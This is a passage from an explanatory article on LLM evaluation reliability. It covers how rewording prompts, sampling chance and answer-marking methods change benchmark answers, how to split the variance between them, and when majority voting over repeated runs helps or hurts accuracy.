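A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Even one swap between two closely matched models counts as an altered ranking, so the effect is smaller than it sounds. The average correlation with the original ranking, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, slightly more disruption than one swap of neighbours. Padding with new lines lowered the correlation to 0.63, a substantial reshuffle.

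Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings of 34 models barely changed under paraphrasing. Average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so most of the models were too far apart to change places. The method also smoothed out the effect of any single rewording, because it compared the original ranking with one based on typical scores over many mixtures of paraphrases.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in correctness came from changes to the prompt rather than from differences in question difficulty. The share was more than a quarter for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open-weight ones. These are upper limits, because the researchers collected only one answer per version and could not separate the effect of wording from chance. For a model that is right 77% of the time, a share of one quarter means that two versions of a question get one right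 and one wrong answer about 9% of the time. Most of the paraphrase losses in the table would suggest a much lower rate, although the share covers all 15 prompt changes, not just paraphrases.

### Changed answers that an average hides

A change in accuracy is the net difference between answers that became right and answers that became wrong. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After the questions are reworded, ten of its right answers become wrong and ten of its wrong answers become right. Accuracy is still 70%, but 20 answers have changed. If the model also switches from one wrong option to another on five questions, 25 answers have changed.

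In general, let $b$ be the share of questions that go from right to wrong, $c$ the share that go from wrong to right, and $d$ the share that go from one wrong answer to another. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = c - b$$

$$\text{share of changed answers} = b + c + d$$

Someone comparing two models on a leaderboard may need only the first figure. Someone relying on one answer to one question needs the second.

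Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of cancellation in recent models. They did not reword the questions, but put meaningless text in front of them, made up of about 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words. Each question received 20 runs without the filler and 20 with it, two for each of ten filler texts. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in the share of right answers to question $i$, their measure of instability over $N$ questions is

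$$I = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

The absolute value stops gains and losses from cancelling out. They then subtracted the amount of change that chance alone would produce.

On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1 averaged 78.0% without the filler, and adding it changed that average by 0.0 points. But the average absolute change per question was 4.3 points, and accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. For GPT-5.5, the average rose by 0.3 points, while accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 10.0. The measure probably understates the effect of any one filler text, because a question that some texts helped and others hurt could show no overall change.

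The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so there was no common set of fragile questions to remove from the test. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason first reduced its instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Even ten tokens of filler noticeably affected the models that Zhang and colleagues tested at that length.

Lunardi and colleagues tested 34 models on six multiple-choice tests with four options per question. They took each model's most probable answer, which removes sampling noise. Averaged over the models, between 15% and 30% of questions, depending on the test, received at least two different answers across the original wording and its five paraphrases. Up to about 5% received exactly three.

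Accuracy usually fell as well. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording. The models may have seen the original questions in training. Lunardi and colleagues found larger losses on older tests, which would fit this explanation, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant. Paraphrases that changed a question's meaning would also lower accuracy.

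Most of these models date from 2024, so the proportions may not hold for current ones. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) found in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that stability across wordings tends to rise with accuracy on a task.

The share of changed answers also depends on how many wordings a study tries. In the 34-model study, it rose with each added paraphrase. If each new wording had an independent 3% chance of changing an answer, the answers to 14% of questions would change at least once over five paraphrases, and 28% over eleven. Real changes are not independent, because they cluster on questions where the model is uncertain, but the share of changed answers still means little without the number of wordings.

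A low count does not always mean that a model is answering well, because a model that gives the same option number regardless of the question never changes its answer. Six of the 34 models scored between 22% and 27% on every test, which is what one would expect from such a model.

### How much of the change comes from marking

Some reported instability comes from how answers are scored. In one of Alkaeed's examples, a model returned a diagnosis of chronic lung disease in a field labelled "answer", as instructed. After some words in the prompt changed, it gave the same diagnosis but labelled the field "My answer is", so a program looking for the original label would find no answer.

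Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such problems explain much of the instability in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions. For multiple-choice tests, they compared two marking methods. One compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options, and the other used a second language model to judge whether the written answer matched the right one.

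On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the first method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the second method, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average correlation between rankings of four open-weight models under different templates rose from 0.30 with the first method to 0.92 with the second.

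The marking program does not have to be a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about as stable as those from the language-model judge. Marking causes problems when it depends on the same format the test is varying.

Brittlebench shows signs of this problem. Its multiple-choice marking accepts only an option letter inside a special tag. When the prompt included solved examples, padding it with quotation marks lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 33.1% to 10.7%. Random guessing would score at least about 20%, so many of the failures must have been missing or unreadable answers rather than wrong choices. The largest loss in the Brittlebench table, 21.6 points, comes from the same model and kind of padding, but without solved examples.

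Its GSM8K results look doubtful too. Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% on the original questions, below the 56.5% that PaLM-540B scored in 2022 without voting. The standard marking script probably missed many correct answers. If so, the model's 11.8-point gain after augmentation may have come from answers in a format the script could read more easily.

On HumanEval, word-level damage reduced the same model's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. Models copied the split words from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the programs would not run. These failures don't show that the model misunderstood the task.

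Strict marking does not explain other results. Lunardi and colleagues accepted only an option number, but they used the same instructions and answer format for every wording, so strict marking should have affected the original and the paraphrases about equally. Even so, 15% to 30% of questions received more than one answer. However, they read each answer from the first token, and a model might answer differently after writing out its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had a language model mark every response and still found large changes on individual questions.

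Hua and colleagues themselves provide the best evidence against the objection. They asked people to mark answers to 50 questions from each test, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, where the model was Gemma 2, this share was 48%.

Hua and colleagues conclude from these results that templates have little effect on correctness. That fairly describes the averages, which moved by a point or less for most models on ARC-Challenge, but not the individual answers. The 27% also understates how many answers changed, because it leaves out questions on which the model switched from one wrong answer to another.

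Better marking therefore removes some of the apparent instability, but much of it remains. A test can distinguish marking problems from real changes in the answer by recording unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. ProtectionBench does this with a third label, "unknown", for responses that commit to neither action. If a rewording mainly produces more unreadable answers, the test needs a clearer answer format or a more flexible marker. The wording or chance has changed the answer itself only when readable answers move from one option to another.

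## Separating the effect of wording from the effect of chance

A readable answer that changes after a rewording may have changed by chance, since the model might have given the new answer on a second run of the original prompt. To find out, one has to rerun the original prompt and count how often its answer changes.

### The rerun control

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gets it right with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.8 under another. One run of each wording will give different answers 26% of the time. But two runs of the first wording will differ 18% of the time, and two runs of the second 32%, an average of 25%. A single changed answer is therefore hardly any evidence that the two wordings affect the model differently.

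In general, if the model is right with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other, one run of each gives different answers with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p(1-p) + q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first two terms on the right sum to the average of the two rerun rates, $2p(1-p)$ and $2q(1-q)$. Only the squared gap comes from the wording. A gap of 0.1 adds one percentage point, while the gap of 0.7 between the first and last wordings adds 49.

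Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran this control on four models in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. Each model answered about 400 questions from three tests under seven wordings, five times per wording, at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, runs of different wordings differed in correctness more often than runs of the same wording. For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. Without the reruns, more than a third of that 17.2% would have been wrongly attributed to wording. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on a test of short factual questions, where it was right only about 1% of the time, so its correctness had little room to vary.

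Rerunning a single wording also misrepresents how reliable a model is for people who phrase the question differently. In the four-wording example, two runs of one randomly chosen wording are both right 39.5% of the time, and at least one is right 70.5% of the time. If two people each choose a wording at random, both get the right answer 30% of the time, but at least one does 80% of the time. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with five attempts. Spreading the attempts over five wordings instead of one lowered the chance that all five were right by 0.5 to 11.3 points and raised the chance that at least one was right by 1.1 to 9.7 points.

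Edits that deliberately change a prompt's meaning also need a control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without that comparison, the gender-swap result would have looked like evidence of bias. Rerunning the original questions would show how much of the 14.1% was due to chance.

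A model may still be biased even if gender swaps and paraphrases change its answers equally often, because the swaps may push answers in one direction while the paraphrases change them in no consistent direction. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested the direction of the changes and found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

### Splitting the variance

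To measure how much wording and chance each contribute, score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let $p_w$ be the probability of a right answer under wording $w$. The law of total variance splits the variance of the score $Y$ into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_w(p_w) + \mathbb{E}_w[p_w(1-p_w)]$$

The first part is the wording variance, which measures how far apart the probabilities are. The second is the chance variance, the average variation between runs of one wording. The table gives both for the four wordings, assuming they are equally common.

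| | Probability of a right answer | Squared distance from the mean | $p_w(1-p_w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording 1** | 0.9 | 0.1225 | 0.09 |
| **Wording 2** | 0.8 | 0.0625 | 0.16 |
| **Wording 3** | 0.3 | 0.0625 | 0.21 |
| **Wording 4** | 0.2 | 0.1225 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | 0.55 | 0.0925 | 0.155 |

The total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, as it must be for a score that is 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. Wording accounts for 37% of it and chance for 63%, even though the wording determines which answer is most common.

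Each variance is half the rate at which two answers differ. Two people who each choose one of the four wordings at random get different answers 49.5% of the time, so the total variance is 0.2475. Two runs of one randomly chosen wording differ 31% of the time, so the chance variance is 0.155. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, the same conversion gives a chance variance of 0.033 and a wording variance of about 0.053.

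A test with many questions adds a third part, because some questions are harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the law to separate variation between questions from variation between runs. With wording included, the split becomes

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_q(\bar p_q) + \mathbb{E}_q[\text{Var}_w(p_{qw})] + \mathbb{E}_{q,w}[p_{qw}(1-p_{qw})]$$

where $\bar p_q$ is the average probability of a right answer to question $q$ over its wordings. Suppose a test consists of the example question and an easy one that the model gets right with probability 0.95 under every wording. Question difficulty then contributes 0.04, wording 0.046 and chance 0.101. The wording variance is half its earlier value because the easy question has none.

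### At least two runs per wording

Nobody can observe $p_w$ directly. An experiment with $W$ wordings and $K$ runs of each yields $W$ shares of right answers, and each share varies by chance around its true probability. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the resulting formula for a set of prompts with $K$ responses each. Applied to wordings, it is

$$\text{observed variance between wordings} = \text{wording variance} + \frac{\text{chance variance}}{K}$$

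For the four wordings, the observed variance would on average be:

| Runs per wording | Observed variance | Excess over the true 0.0925 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.2475 | 168% |
| **2** | 0.1700 | 84% |
| **10** | 0.1080 | 17% |
| **50** | 0.0956 | 3% |

With one run per wording, the observed variance combines the effects of wording and chance. It would be 0.2475 for any set of wordings with an average accuracy of 55%, whether the model is right with probability 0.55 under every wording or always right under some wordings and always wrong under the rest. One run per wording therefore gives only an upper limit on the variance due to wording, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge about their Brittlebench estimates.

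A second run of each wording lets us separate the two parts. Half the share of wordings whose two runs differ is an estimate of the chance variance. In the example, that share is 31% on average, so the estimate is 0.155. Subtracting half of 0.155 from the observed 0.17 leaves 0.0925, the true wording variance. The estimate from a single question is very rough, since with four wordings the share can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so in practice it is averaged over many questions.

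The wording variance and the chance variance can be compared only if all the runs use the same temperature, because temperature affects both. If greedy decoding gave the leading answer to each of the four wordings, the model would always be right under the first two and always wrong under the others, so the wording variance would be 0.25 and the chance variance zero. Sampling from the same model gives a wording variance of 0.0925 and a chance variance of 0.155.

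Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) made this comparison for some of the models they tested in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, such as how important God is in the respondent's life. To measure the effect of wording, they ran each question once under each of 30 system prompts, which varied the tone and the description of the respondent. To measure the effect of chance, they ran one prompt ten times. For the open-weight models, the wording runs used a temperature of 0 and the reruns a temperature of 1.

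The commercial models ran at their default settings, which caused other problems. The wording figure for GPT-4o comes from one sampled run per prompt, so it already includes variation from chance, and adding the rerun figure counts that variation twice. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rerun variation was zero by construction, which Nguyen and Ahmad attribute to the lack of a seed setting in Anthropic's service. They describe the figure as a lower limit but use it in their calculation as if the model were perfectly stable.

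One study reports that noise exceeded the differences between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Its measure of noise adds the standard deviations for wording and chance, which gives a larger total than adding the variances and taking the square root. The 49 is therefore a poor guide to how much noise there was, and it doesn't show how much came from wording. A more secure result from the same study is that a combative tone in the system prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries. The model ran at temperature zero, so sampling noise cannot explain the shift, though a change of tone is bigger than a paraphrase.

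### Dividing a budget of runs

The same two variances determine how best to spend a fixed number of runs. If the goal is to estimate a model's average accuracy on one question across all the ways people might ask it, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{wording variance}}{W} + \frac{\text{chance variance}}{WK}$$

The chance term depends only on the total number of runs, $WK$, but the wording term shrinks only with more wordings. Suppose a large pool of wordings has the same two variances as in the example. The table compares four ways to divide 50 runs among wordings.

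| Wordings × runs of each | From wording | From chance | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 × 50** | 0.0925 | 0.0031 | 0.0956 | 0.31 |
| **5 × 10** | 0.0185 | 0.0031 | 0.0216 | 0.15 |
| **25 × 2** | 0.0037 | 0.0031 | 0.0068 | 0.08 |
| **50 × 1** | 0.0019 | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.07 |

Running one wording 50 times gives a precise estimate for that wording but a poor one for the question. A majority vote over those runs would only return the answer that wording favours. Running 50 wordings once each gives the most precise average, but it cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of chance. Running 25 wordings twice each makes it possible to separate them and increases the standard error only from 0.07 to 0.08.

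This calculation treats new wordings as free, but someone has to write and check them. If a new wording costs $c$ times as much as a run, the number of runs per wording that minimises the variance for a given budget is

$$K = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\text{chance variance}}{\text{wording variance}}}$$

For the example, a wording that costs as much as ten runs justifies about four runs of each.

For the average score on a whole test, the budget also has to cover questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested 200 MMLU questions with four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight runs of each combination. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the terms involving wording together accounted for only 2.7%. The best plan was therefore to add questions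 until they ran out, then add wordings. With larger budgets, this plan had about half the error of using a single wording. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the best plan.

The 2.7% is a share of the uncertainty in an average over 200 questions, so it doesn't show how much individual answers depend on wording. The share also depends heavily on which wordings are included. Messing left out a fifth wording that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses to it broke off before giving an answer. Marking those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

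### How large the parts are in practice

Repeating one prompt measures only the variance due to chance. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) ran every question in a revised version of MMLU ten times. They counted an answer as consistent if it appeared in at least nine of the ten runs.

| | Questions with a consistent answer, temperature 0.3 | Same, temperature 1.0 |
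|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | 53% | 11% |
| **Llama 3 8B Instruct** | 79% | 50% |
| **DeepSeek 7B** | 74% | 34% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 98% | 94% |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 99% | 98% |
| **Qwen2.5 72B** | 96% | 87% |

Consistency depends on training as well as model size. On MedQA, a medical exam, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without medical training was consistent on 72% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, while a medically trained version was consistent on 96%. These results come from an earlier version of the work, *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2025). Most of the runs stopped after three tokens, so the models answered without reasoning first.

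Nine matching answers out of ten don't show that a model gives the same answer 99% of the time, although Pinhanez and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. A model that gives its most likely answer with probability 0.9 will produce at least nine matches in ten 74% of the time, and one with probability 0.8 will do so 38% of the time. In the four-wording example, the question would usually count as consistent under the first wording and inconsistent under the other three.

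The average accuracy of most models barely changed between repetitions. Llama 3 8B at a temperature of 1.0 gave consistent answers to only 11% of questions, yet the standard deviation of its overall accuracy was 0.6 percentage points. A standard deviation this small is normal for a long test. With 3,000 questions and a chance variance of 0.155 per question, it would be about 0.7 points.

Open-ended tasks leave more room for variation from both wording and chance. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times per model at default settings. Software scored the ideas for originality from 1 to 5.

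| Share of variance due to | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of model** | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| **Prompt, across all models** | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| **Prompt, differing by model** | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| **Chance between runs** | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, so the 36.4% does not measure sensitivity to paraphrase. Only four made minor changes to the basic prompt: new phrasing, a different format, a different order and random typos. The average originality score was 3.49 for the basic prompt, 3.48 with typos and 3.63 with new phrasing, but 3.89 with the creative persona.

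For the basic prompt and its four minor variants, the published averages and standard deviations imply a within-model variance of about 0.007 from wording and 0.008 from chance. Across all ten prompts, the prompt accounted for more than four times as much variance as chance. Chance also looks small for originality because each run's score averages all the ideas in that run.

Product recommendations seem to depend more on wording. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) compared the brands that GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended after searching the web. It measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands on both divided by the number on either, so identical lists score 1. About 6,000 reruns of unchanged prompts gave average overlaps of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its reasoning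 setting. In about 6,000 more runs, cosmetic rewordings such as "top CRM" for "best CRM" (software for managing customer relationships) gave an overlap of 0.288. Rewordings that added a condition, such as a region, gave 0.135, but these also changed the request.

The gap between reruns and cosmetic rewordings is large, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers reran 50 prompts but reworded a different set of about 20, and recommendations in some product categories may be more stable than in others. Some rewordings may also have changed how many brands the model listed. If "recommend a CRM" produces one brand and "what are the best CRMs" produces five, including the first, the overlap is only 0.2 even though the two answers are compatible. Jack and colleagues work for a company, Unusual, and argue against rival methods of tracking how often AI assistants mention a brand, so they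 may have a commercial interest in the result.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) compares two similar prompts that each asked for a ranked list of 20 genes from the same experimental data, so list length does not confound the comparison. Some models chose nearly the same genes under both wordings, while others chose almost entirely different ones. These differences persisted even when each prompt gave highly stable lists on reruns. Wording can therefore have a large effect even when chance has little, and rerunning the same prompt would not reveal it.

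Wording can also affect the ratings that language models give. Messing had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, with the judges' instructions worded in several ways. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average rating, but another 12.4% came from wording effects that differed between judges and largely cancelled out in the average. The choice of judge contributed 43.8%. In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they ignore both wording and the choice of judge.

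## When a majority vote over repeated runs helps

A majority vote is meant to remove chance variation between runs. Its effect on accuracy depends on how often the right answer comes up compared with the most common wrong one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematics of voting on a factual question goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published a theorem about majority decisions in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of $N$ voters has the same probability $p$ of being right. If $N$ is odd and the voters are independent, the majority is right with probability

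$$P_N = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

Condorcet showed that if $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with $N$ and approaches 1. With $p = 0.6$, a majority vote over three runs is right 65% of the time, over 11 runs 75%, and over 101 runs 98%. With $p = 0.4$, the probability falls as $N$ grows, and the corresponding figures are 35%, 25% and 2%.

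The theorem therefore requires that the voters be independent and that each be right more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why these conditions are rarely both met. Jurors who hear the same lying witness tend to make the same mistake, so their votes are correlated. Looking only at trials with exactly that evidence can restore independence, but in those trials each juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

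Repeated runs, too, may not be both independent and right more than half the time. Runs of one prompt are independent because they are separate draws from the same answer distribution, but the model may be right less than half the time on that prompt. Over a whole test, the model may be right more than half the time, but runs of the same question then tend to be right or wrong together because some questions are harder than others.

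There is good evidence that runs of one prompt are independent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compared five sessions in which Meta's Llama 3.2 1B attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times. A problem's success rate varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, so the correlation between runs of the same problem was only 0.0007.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated runs are independent when the majority answer is wrong. They estimated how often a model gave each answer to a question, simulated independent votes at those rates, and compared the simulation with other runs of the same question. For five open-weight models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, the simulation reproduced essentially all the agreement seen when the majority was wrong. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family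 on AIME, it reproduced 59% to 78%. The GPT-4.1 runs came from 53 people who each wrote their own prompts, so differences in wording may explain the remaining agreement.

### Convergence on the leading answer

Condorcet's threshold of one half does not apply when a question has more than two possible answers. As the number of runs grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability, so the vote converges on the most probable answer. The vote's accuracy on that question therefore tends to 100% if that answer is right and to zero if it is wrong, even if many runs give the right answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that the only exception is an exact tie between the right answer and a rival, which the right answer wins half the time.

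The speed of convergence depends on $\gamma$, the leading answer's lead in probability over the runner-up. With $A$ possible answers and $N$ runs, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives the bound

$$P(\text{the vote returns the leading answer}) \geq 1 - (A-1)\,e^{-N\gamma^2/2}$$

Because the lead is squared in the bound, halving it quadruples the number of runs needed for the same guarantee. The bound overestimates how many runs are needed. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the vote needs about 270 runs to return the leading answer 95% of the time, while the bound gives about 600. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, 15 runs are enough.

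A vote can therefore return the right answer even when most runs are wrong, as long as the errors scatter. Roitman gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time. If the other 70% of runs are spread evenly over 14 wrong answers, each gets 5%, and a vote over 40 runs returns the right answer nearly every time. If one wrong answer instead gets 40% and the remaining 30% is scattered, a vote over 40 runs is right only about a fifth of the time. That is worse than a single run, and adding more runs lowers the accuracy further.

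When wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can win the vote without appearing in most runs. In Bay and Yearick's data on the 500 maths problems, Llama 3.2 1B gave the right answer in more than half its runs on only 20% of the problems. But the vote scored 45%, because the right answer was the most common one on that share of problems, compared with about 27% for a single run. The accuracy of the vote levelled off after about 64 runs. At least one of the 256 runs was right on 88% of the problems, but a vote can only select the most common answer.

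Errors can spread over fewer different answers on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones. With four options, the most likely answer always has a probability of at least 25%, so a right answer with a probability of 20% can never be the most likely. On an open-ended maths problem, a right answer with a probability of 20% can still be the most likely if the errors are spread over enough different answers that each has a probability below 20%.

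### Why average accuracy misleads

A model's average accuracy on a test does not determine whether voting will raise its score. Suppose a model answers half of a test's two-answer questions correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.4. Its single-run accuracy is 65%, but its majority-vote accuracy approaches 50% as the number of runs grows, because the majority is almost always right on the first half and wrong on the second. Applying Condorcet's theorem to the 65% average would wrongly predict accuracy near 100%.

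| Runs in the vote | Accuracy on the easier half | Accuracy on the harder half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| **3** | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| **7** | 99.7% | 29.0% | 64.4% |
| **11** | 99.97% | 24.7% | 62.3% |
| **101** | about 100% | 2% | 51% |

Three runs are slightly better than one, but seven are worse. The first few runs bring almost all the possible gain on the easier questions because the right answer has a large lead. Losses on the harder questions build up more slowly because the wrong answer leads by only 20 points.

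A later version of the jury theorem covers this situation by allowing voters to be incompetent on some questions. With very many voters, the accuracy of the majority vote is then close to the share of questions on which they are competent, plus half the share on which they are at chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding voters still never lowers accuracy if a competence of 0.6 is at least as common as one of 0.4, a competence of 0.7 is at least as common as one of 0.3, and so on. The example doesn't meet this condition because the model is right with probability 0.4 on half the questions and with probability 0.6 on none.

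Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this rise and fall in the vote's accuracy on real data as they increased the number of runs from 2 to 1,000. They used GPT-3.5, now several generations old, to fact-check 500 claims, each with four possible verdicts. The right verdict had a probability of 67% on one easy claim, but only 34% on one hard claim, where a wrong verdict had 56%. When they separated the easy questions from the hard ones, accuracy rose steadily on the easy questions and fell steadily on the hard ones.

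For a test with two answers per question and two levels of difficulty, they also worked out the best number of runs. Let $\alpha$ be the share of easier questions, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of a right answer on the easier and harder ones. If accuracy rises and then falls, it peaks, up to rounding, at

$$N^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

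For the example, this gives 2.8, which is consistent with the table's peak at three runs. If 80% of the questions were of the easier kind, five runs would be best, and the vote would score 86%, compared with 80% for a single run.

The formula requires an estimate of how difficult the questions are. Chen and colleagues proposed fitting a more general version to a small set of questions with known answers. Their curves matched their own data well. The method gives the number of runs to use on a whole test, but it does not identify which questions the vote will get wrong.

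Adding runs to a majority vote improves accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is right, and on tests made up almost entirely of such questions. Bay and Yearick analysed records of 10,000 runs per question on GSM8K and found that voting raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 77% to 87% and of Llama 3 70B from 93% to 97%. Some accounts still present more runs as a safe improvement without this condition. Roitman, for example, lists accuracy that "improves monotonically" as a property of the method, with little further gain after about 40 runs.

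### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

People often explain the limits of voting by saying that a model's errors are correlated. For repeated runs of one model, this correlation is simply another description of the differences in difficulty between questions. If $\theta$ is the probability of a right answer on a randomly chosen question and $s$ is its average over the test, the correlation between two runs of the same question is

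$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{s(1-s)}$$

In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the variance is 0.0625 and $s(1-s)$ is 0.2275, so $\rho$ is about 0.27. Suppose someone picks a question at random and runs it twice. If the first run is right, the question is probably one of the easier ones, and the second run is right 75% of the time. If the first is wrong, the second is right only 47% of the time. The difference, about 27 points, is the correlation, which arises even though neither run influences the other.

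Survey researchers use the same quantity to correct for interviewing several people in one household. $N$ runs of one question carry as much information about average accuracy as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

runs of separate questions. In the example, eight runs are worth about 2.7, and no number of runs is worth more than $1/\rho$, or about 3.6. Bay and Yearick calculated correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and a harder maths test. For estimating a model's average score, 10,000 runs of one question were therefore worth only about two runs of separate questions.

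This figure describes the precision of the average and does not predict the accuracy of the vote. If eight runs were equivalent to about three independent runs, each right 65% of the time, the vote would be right about 72% of the time, but it is actually right 64% of the time.

Voting can even help on one test and hurt on another when both have the same average accuracy and the same correlation. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.76 on 83% of the questions and with probability 0.1 on the other 17%. Single-run accuracy is again 65% and $\rho$ is again about 0.27, but a long vote now scores 83% instead of 50%. The score of a long vote depends on how many questions have the right answer as the model's most common answer, and the correlation does not measure that.

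### How a vote magnifies the effect of wording

The most common answer can depend on how the question is worded, so the result of a vote can too. The table shows this for the earlier example of a two-answer question with four wordings.

| | One run | Vote over 11 runs | Very long vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wording 1** | 90% | 99.97% | 100% |
| **Wording 2** | 80% | 98.8% | 100% |
| **Wording 3** | 30% | 7.8% | 0% |
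| **Wording 4** | 20% | 1.2% | 0% |
| **Average** | 55% | 52% | 50% |

Someone who uses the fourth wording has a one-in-five chance of getting the right answer from a single run. A majority vote over many runs removes that chance and makes the result depend entirely on the wording, as greedy decoding would if it always gave the most common answer.

Two people who each choose a wording at random disagree about as often as before, 50% of the time instead of 49.5%. But each now gets the same answer every time they repeat the vote, so neither can tell from their results that the other's wording would give a different one.

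### Voting on hard science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted the questions on which voting lowers accuracy. He ran each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times on two small models, with one fixed prompt and a temperature of 0.7. For each question, he compared the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 runs with that of a single run.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
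|---|---|---|
| **Questions on which voting lowered accuracy** | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| **95% interval** | 49.5% to 63.6% | 59.1% to 71.7% |
| **Average accuracy, one run** | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| **Average accuracy, vote over 64 runs** | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| **Largest loss on one question** | 47 points | 46 points |
| **Largest gain on one question** | 66 points | 70 points |

Bahuguna formed his hypotheses on 47 of the questions and fixed his predictions before analysing the other 151. On those 151, voting lowered accuracy on 60.3% of questions for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama, so the result was not specific to the first 47. Voting also did not raise Qwen's average accuracy on the 151 questions.

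Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average if the gains on the rest are large enough. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time on each of six questions, where a particular wrong answer is the most common, and 70% of the time on each of four others. A majority vote over many runs lowers accuracy to nearly 0% on the six and raises it to nearly 100% on the four, so average accuracy rises from 37% to about 40%.

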